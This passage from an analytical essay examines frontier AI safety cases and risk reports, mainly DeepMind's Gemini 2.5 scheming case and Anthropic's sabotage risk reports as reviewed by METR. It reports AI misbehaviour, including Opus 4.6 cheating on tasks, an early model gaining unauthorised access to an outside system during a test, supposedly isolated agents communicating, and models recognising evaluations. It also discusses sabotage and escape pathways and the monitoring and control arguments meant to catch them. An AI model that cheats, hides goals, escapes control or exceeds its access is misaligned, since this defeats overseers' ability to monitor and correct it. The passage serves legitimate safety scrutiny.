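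The last counter-case, another challenge to relevance, is that tests of a model provide no evidence about the company that runs it. Developers keep updating their models, and results for one version may not apply to the next. The safety case also doesn't specify who can stop a release, or how the company would resist commercial pressure to weaken its oversight. DeepMind could reply that such matters belong in company-wide documents, which is reasonable if those documents exist and someone has checked that they cover what the case needs. The organisations responsible for the Nimrod failed to ensure this.

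### The same argument for cyberattacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out an inability argument about misuse. It breaks the risk of cyberattacks into scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In its main example, a technically skilled person with no security training uses the model to look for flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer has to show, through exercises that stand in for the real work, that the model wouldn't raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

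Here the developer has to rule out every scenario, so a single failure defeats the case. The template suggests testing the easiest scenarios, on the assumption that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. That assumption is doubtful for AI systems, which can be good at some hard tasks and bad at easier ones.

The template also states many of the assumptions that the reviewers found missing from DeepMind's case, so a reviewer can object to them. For instance, it has a separate claim that the exercises are good enough substitutes for real attacks, and it labels some other claims as assumptions made without evidence.

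The template defines inability as being unable to do something "even absent any safeguards". An argument that relies on safeguards is a *control* argument. But the template doesn't keep to its definition of inability. Nobody can test a model on kinds of attack nobody has thought of yet, so for those the template relies on the developer's plan for detecting new attacks and shutting the model down, which is a safeguard.

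DeepMind's case also mixes the two kinds of argument. A model needs exceptional stealth only if someone is watching it carefully, so what the model can't do depends on how well the company oversees it.

### A robot company borrows the case

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and others, August 2026) tried to apply DeepMind's safety case to an invented customer, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people in factories and laboratories. RobotCorp wants an AI coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots, and would like to rely on DeepMind's case for the risk of scheming.

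RobotCorp couldn't rely on DeepMind's safety case, even before the team considered the case's unresolved defeaters. DeepMind's argument covered use inside Google, under Google's oversight, and in the paper's words, "A customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". RobotCorp also had a much lower limit on harm. It would accept no deaths and at most $10 million in losses, a hundredth of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm.

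At first, the team kept DeepMind's assumption that oversight works as well on AI systems as on people. They later withdrew it because no measurement could count for or against it, and commented, "An argument that cannot fail isn't helping the case." They replaced it with a claim that RobotCorp could test. The company would plant harmful changes in its code and measure what share its checks caught, assuming an opponent who programs at least as well as its best reviewer. The team also added physical limits on the robots that no software can override. In Dewar's terms, these limits are a hedge, because they reduce the harm if the model can scheme after all.

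The team had not yet gathered evidence for any of the new controls, so RobotCorp now had to decide whether to keep paying for the safety work rather than whether to deploy the agent. The team left DeepMind's inability argument in the draft as extra support but planned to remove it from the next version.

An inability case that held without any oversight would be very useful to customers. According to the August paper, however, such arguments will "likely no longer be viable" for the most capable models. The paper cites an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026 in which roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate (METR, 2026). Because a safeguard failed, the incident is also a warning to developers who turn to control arguments instead.

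The review showed that DeepMind's safety conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro depended on how well Google oversees its models. DeepMind had supported its claim about oversight mainly by comparing the models to employees. The RobotCorp exercise turned that comparison into something a company could measure, though so far only in theory. The review did not establish whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could have caused severe harm by scheming.

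## Load-bearing assumptions in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published several reports on the risks of its Claude models, and METR has reviewed them since 2025, often with access to unpublished material. Readers can therefore follow the same assumptions across reports as the models improved and the reviewers asked questions. Google DeepMind's outside reviewers, by contrast, examined a single safety case and had little contact with the company.

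Anthropic published the first report, a pilot, in October 2025. The company wanted practice because its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks, would require it to argue that its models were safe enough once they reached a certain level of ability. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain that they called it a risk report, not a safety case, because it describes the existing risk without arguing that the risk met a target set in advance. Haddon-Cave had wanted to rename safety cases for a similar reason.

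### The answer that changed

The pilot report covered sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged this risk very low for Claude Opus 4, though not completely negligible. It argued that the model was unreliable at highly complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

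For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR drew up a checklist of assumptions that it expected to be load-bearing, and asked Anthropic whether it could confirm each one. They included the following:

- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce the abilities METR was worried about.
- The model had no surprising tools or features that METR hadn't heard of.
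- Anthropic knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning would look more honest or innocent than it was. In particular, training had not penalised the model for writing about scheming or cheating.
- Nobody had seen the model do badly on purpose at any point in its training.
- METR's access to the model was good enough to bring out roughly its best performance.

Testing the finished model can't settle most of these questions, because they are about its history or about what its developer knows.

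Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The mistake mattered because Anthropic reads this reasoning for signs of trouble, and a model that is penalized for writing about cheating may stop writing about it but keep cheating.

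METR also wanted to compare the answers with what employees believed. It managed to interview only one, who had not seen the company's answers, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. The answers remain unpublished.

The report changed a good deal because of METR's review. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but asked Anthropic to state more clearly which evidence was critical, so that readers would know what could change the conclusion.

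### Four claims and eight pathways

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 again concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It made four general claims:

1. Models that Anthropic trains by its current methods are relatively unlikely to have dangerous goals that they pursue consistently.
2. Anthropic's alignment tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
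3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from those tests.
4. Opus 4.6 is too limited in its unwritten reasoning and long-term planning to do anything ambitious and harmful without great difficulty, given the company's safeguards.

Anthropic did not think any of the first three claims was enough by itself to rule out dangerous goals. The claims also depend on one another. Finding no evidence of hidden goals is reassuring only if the model couldn't have concealed the evidence.

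Anthropic then described eight pathways by which sabotage could enable a catastrophe. For each pathway, it rated how much reassurance came from the model's apparent lack of inclination to pursue it, and how much came from monitoring and related safeguards. The last column of the table gives METR's verdict on the claim that the pathway adds little risk.

| Pathway | Reassurance from lack of inclination | Reassurance from safeguards | METR's verdict |
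|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose | Strong | Weak | Mostly agree |
| Sabotaging particular safety research | Moderate | Moderate | Agree |
| Planting flaws in code to help future models | Moderate | Moderate | Agree |
| Poisoning future models' training data | Strong | Moderate | Mostly agree |
| Escaping and operating independently | Moderate | Moderate | Agree |
| Running unsupervised inside Anthropic | Moderate | Weak | Agree |
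| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Moderate | Moderate | Agree |
| Distorting decisions in major governments | Strong | Weak | Mostly agree |

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR expressed reservations about exactly the three pathways for which Anthropic relied most on the model's lack of inclination. METR explained that the alignment tests were not sensitive enough to give strong assurance about the model's inclinations. Anthropic had shown how much its argument about each pathway relied on the model lacking the inclination, so a reader can see which conclusions this doubt weakens. The other pathways mostly require difficult actions, so the model's limited abilities also make them less likely.

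### When the assessment stops applying

Anthropic also listed 13 conditions under which its assessment would extend to later models. It called each one a "load-bearing claim that could plausibly be invalidated", and gave examples of what might invalidate it. These are four of them:

| Condition | What could undermine it |
|---|---|
| Progress is gradual. | Anthropic trains a new model with at least five times as much reinforcement learning as the last one. |
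| People can see what the model is doing. | Fewer than 25 technical staff have meaningful visibility into its behaviour in a setting where one of the pathways clearly applies. |
| The model is not dramatically better at subtle harmful action. | It scores over 60% on a test of completing a hidden side task. Opus 4.6 scored 18%. |
| No major government relies heavily on a Claude model for high-stakes decisions. | Credible evidence shows that a government where Claude is in use relies on AI in this way. |

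DeepMind's reviewers had asked for a similar statement of what would show that a safety case no longer held. Some of Anthropic's conditions were likely to fail soon. Anthropic gave the example of a new model whose reasoning had improved by as much as leading models did in three months of early 2025, so most successors would probably need a new investigation.

METR noticed that the 2026 list left out one of the pilot's assumptions, that no major AI developer other than Anthropic was using a Claude model at scale in a way that might give the model greater opportunities for sabotage. If that assumption failed, the case against sabotage at other developers would be much weaker, because those companies might have less thorough safeguards. Yet elsewhere in the 2026 report, Anthropic said it expected some other leading AI developers to use Opus 4.6. Its terms of service forbid customers to use Claude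 to build competing models, but Anthropic rated the ban as only a weak safeguard, partly because customer privacy makes it harder to enforce.

This is an objection to the assessment's relevance. Opus 4.6 could be exactly as Anthropic described it and still be riskier at a company that supervised it less closely.

METR found a similar gap in Anthropic's reasoning about misbehaviour that appears only in unusual situations. Anthropic argued that its staff would notice if such misbehaviour spread among copies of the model inside the company. METR accepted that, but said the misbehaviour might start among outside users and then reach the company, a possibility that "seems assumed away without being reasoned about".

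### "Uncertain"

METR agreed, or mostly agreed, with three of the four general claims. It was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals.

One reason was that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed some minor misbehaviour. While measuring how long a task Opus 4.6 could complete, METR recorded 19 runs in which the model cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, Opus 4.5, though the two sets of measurements weren't strictly comparable. Cheating on a task is much less serious than secretly planning a catastrophe, but if the tests can miss one kind of misbehaviour, they may have missed others, some of which might be worse.

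The other main reason was evaluation awareness. Anthropic had tried to address it by basing some tests on real internal use, and by running most of the important tests both with and without suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test. Anthropic considered the risk adequately managed for a model of this ability. METR expected that the model could still recognise many scenarios as artificial, and wanted a deeper analysis of how often it did so and how recognising them changed its behaviour.

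METR was also dissatisfied with the evidence about what the model could do. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability, so they could no longer show its limits. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a staff survey, reporting that none of the 16 participants believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

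This result came after a second round of questions. According to the model's system card, which reports its test results, three of the 16 had originally said that this was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with these five, and all of them changed their answers. They may have misunderstood the question at first, but METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them. If nobody questioned the other eleven in the same way, the process could only have lowered the number who said yes.

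Anthropic acknowledged that this part of its case was more tenuous than for any previous model. It expected that models in the near future could cross the threshold.

### Objections answered in private

METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. METR dropped or softened objections because of some of the replies, which contained evidence that was not in the report it was reviewing.

| What METR wanted to know | What Anthropic said privately | What METR did |
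|---|---|---|
| Could any training tasks have rewarded the model for seeking power? | An AI scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but people had done a basic check of those. It also shared results of further scans. | Reduced the issue from significant to minor |
| How did the model score on a test of subversion that Anthropic had reported as unreliable? | Its score was low. | Dropped the issue |
| Does the model write about its reasoning when it decides to cheat? | In the test METR asked about, it generally does. | Dropped the issue |
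| Why had the model become more willing to help with safety research? | It gave a reason, which METR did not publish. | Dropped the issue |

In another private answer, Anthropic told METR that its experiments on hidden side tasks had some methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at such tasks than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained mistakes nobody had caught.

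After receiving a draft of METR's first review, Anthropic revised its report, and METR reviewed the new version in March. The second *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists two fewer significant issues and six fewer minor ones. METR no longer objected that Anthropic's argument about training focused on reinforcement learning, when misalignment could also arise at other stages. It also dropped its recommendation that Anthropic specify which abilities a saboteur would need, so that people could test for them, and its point about misbehaviour spreading from outside users. METR moved from mostly agreeing to agreeing with the claim about Anthropic's training methods.

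The verdict on hiding goals was still "uncertain", the condition about other developers was still missing, and METR still agreed with the overall conclusion. METR (2026) recommends that people read its review of the February version, which assesses the report as METR first received it. A company can remove an objection by finding better evidence or by rewording a sentence, and readers need to see the original objection to tell which happened.

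### Several quiet weeks

Another reason METR gave for accepting that the risk was very low was that the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability. METR said it would have been less confident without this evidence. Anthropic could not have used it when deciding to release the model, because the model was not yet in wide use outside the company.

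The conclusion therefore stayed the same while some of its support changed. This is reasonable, because a conclusion can still hold when one argument for it fails, though Simplicio mistakenly thinks otherwise in Galileo's dialogue. But the new support also relies on assumptions.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency. If such a tendency would have a 20% chance of going unnoticed during several weeks of public use, then several weeks in which nobody notices it reduce the 2% to about 0.4%. If the model is good at waiting for the right moment to act, and the chance of going unnoticed is 95%, the same weeks reduce the 2% only to 1.9%.

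Anthropic had made a similar point in its report. It thought a misaligned model could in principle do nothing noticeable for many months because it had to avoid being caught, though it considered this very unlikely. Weeks without incident are therefore good evidence against clumsy or impulsive misbehaviour, but their value as evidence against concealed goals depends on the claim that METR was uncertain about. They are better evidence about the model's abilities, since users had good reason to look for impressive things it could do.

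Incidents can also go undiscovered for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test in January 2026. The model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test was misconfigured. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for such incidents in the summer but missed this one because the search left out some transcripts. It found the incident in August while gathering material for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

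This happened in testing before the model's release, so it doesn't contradict what METR said about public use. But in February and March, neither Anthropic in its report nor METR in its review could take it into account.

### Research that speeds up before it is automated

Anthropic's broader risk report from February 2026 also considered whether AI could automate research, including research on AI itself. It concluded that the risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe this way was very low. METR (2026) again accepted the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, and said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Later evidence, including METR's own tests, persuaded it that the model couldn't carry out research in key fields.

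Much of the evidence in the report was another staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also found a flaw in the report's inference. Anthropic had argued that its models couldn't fully automate research, but AI could speed up research a great deal before then, so the risk could rise even if Anthropic was right that full automation was still some way off. If AI tools double the pace of progress, for example, society gets half as long to prepare for each new level of ability, even if no researcher has lost a job. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

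Anthropic has since adopted a threshold based on acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects AI abilities to be improving at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and it is plausible that the cause is AI doing AI research rather than, say, faster growth in computing power.

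This deals with METR's objection about full automation, but the new quantity is hard to measure. In its August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace. Webull, a brokerage that carries financial news, reports that Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements.

The private version of the report was less certain than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would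 have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models was low as of 15 July, the date the risk report covered. But METR also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. These judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to give early warning, so models can cross it while the risk is still low.

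METR had also spent months investigating how fast Anthropic's research was moving by October. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated about twice the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the increase. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

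When the range is that wide, an estimate of 1.97 can't show whether a company has met the threshold. The part about causes is also open to interpretation. If AI accounts for 60% of a doubling and extra computing power for the rest, people could reasonably disagree about whether the threshold has been met. Anthropic could avoid some of this trouble by saying in advance what it will do when the threshold has "plausibly" been met.

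### From "very low" to "low"

The August report also raised Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report. The new rating was mainly about two more capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and one Anthropic calls Model 2, so it doesn't mean that the company changed its mind about Opus 4.6.

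Two claims in Anthropic's report show where its argument is most open to challenge. The company says that severe, undiscovered misalignment with widespread effects on a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". But it says only that it would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if such misalignment existed. If these phrases mean a 1% chance of the misalignment and a 60% chance of preventing the harm, the chance that the misalignment exists and the company fails to prevent the harm is 0.4%. If a critic raises the 1% to 3%, the total triples to 1.2%. Better safeguards would make the total less sensitive to disagreement about the first number.

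Anthropic now lists METR's doubts about Opus 4.6 among the limitations it acknowledges. The company says its models' covert abilities might be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than it believes.

Another August claim is that the threat modelling is sufficient. Anthropic had been more guarded in its Opus 4.6 report, saying that nobody deeply understood the full range of risks. It claimed only that the eight pathways, together with others that the same measures would block, covered the vast majority of the relevant risk. METR agreed with that claim.

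Giving the assumption its own number makes it clear to critics what to challenge. To refute it, they would have to describe a ninth pathway that is reasonably likely and that the existing measures wouldn't block. The pilot had listed nine, including leaks that sabotage the developer. If people look for more pathways and find none, that is some evidence that the list is complete, though how much depends on who looked and how hard they tried.

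In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August argument in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Reviewers who rely only on a report can judge whether its conclusions follow from the evidence they are given, but they can't discover that an answer about training was wrong, as METR did during the pilot.

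### What outsiders can check

METR could have made some of its best objections without private access. Anyone could have compared the survey result in the Opus 4.6 report with the system card, or noticed that a condition from the 2025 list had disappeared. The argument that research can speed up before AI fully automates it requires no data. Outsiders can also test a model once it is released, which is how researchers found some of the misbehaviour that METR cited.

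But outsiders can't test an unreleased model such as Model 2, find out what a company rewarded during training, or tell whether a safeguard is working. The blog post on the August report mentions that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automatic filter meant to reduce the risk from chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic itself had not noticed the gap earlier.

The public has to rely on a reviewer for these matters, and it helps to know how much the reviewer's judgement depends on hidden evidence. Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of the Opus 4.6 report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR read all five and said they had little influence on its conclusions. In its report on four AI companies that spring, METR said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it had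 noted.

By November it could no longer say this. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a serious reason, since a detailed account of how AI accelerates research could help competitors do the same. But it also means that outsiders may see less of the evidence as the acceleration increases.

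METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers of the table know what is missing but not whether METR interpreted it correctly, and METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. But not all hidden information is a trade secret. Anthropic could probably have told the public in August that its research might already be going twice as fast, without showing competitors how to speed up their own.

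A reviewer's independence also depends on what the company can stop it from publishing. Anthropic could veto METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report and had the same right over the October review. It didn't use this power, and METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. For the November assessment, METR had the right to reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR's reviews are a great improvement on QinetiQ's approval of the Nimrod's safety case, which QinetiQ gave without reading the reports. But METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report after the model's release, so the review couldn't have delayed the release.

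METR's challenges corrected a mistaken answer about training, exposed a missing condition, and showed that confidence in Opus 4.6 rested partly on evidence from after its release. They did not overturn Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from its models was low. On automated research, METR and Anthropic now disagree mainly about whether an early warning has already gone off. That disagreement could affect what Anthropic does next, even though both consider the risk from its July models low.
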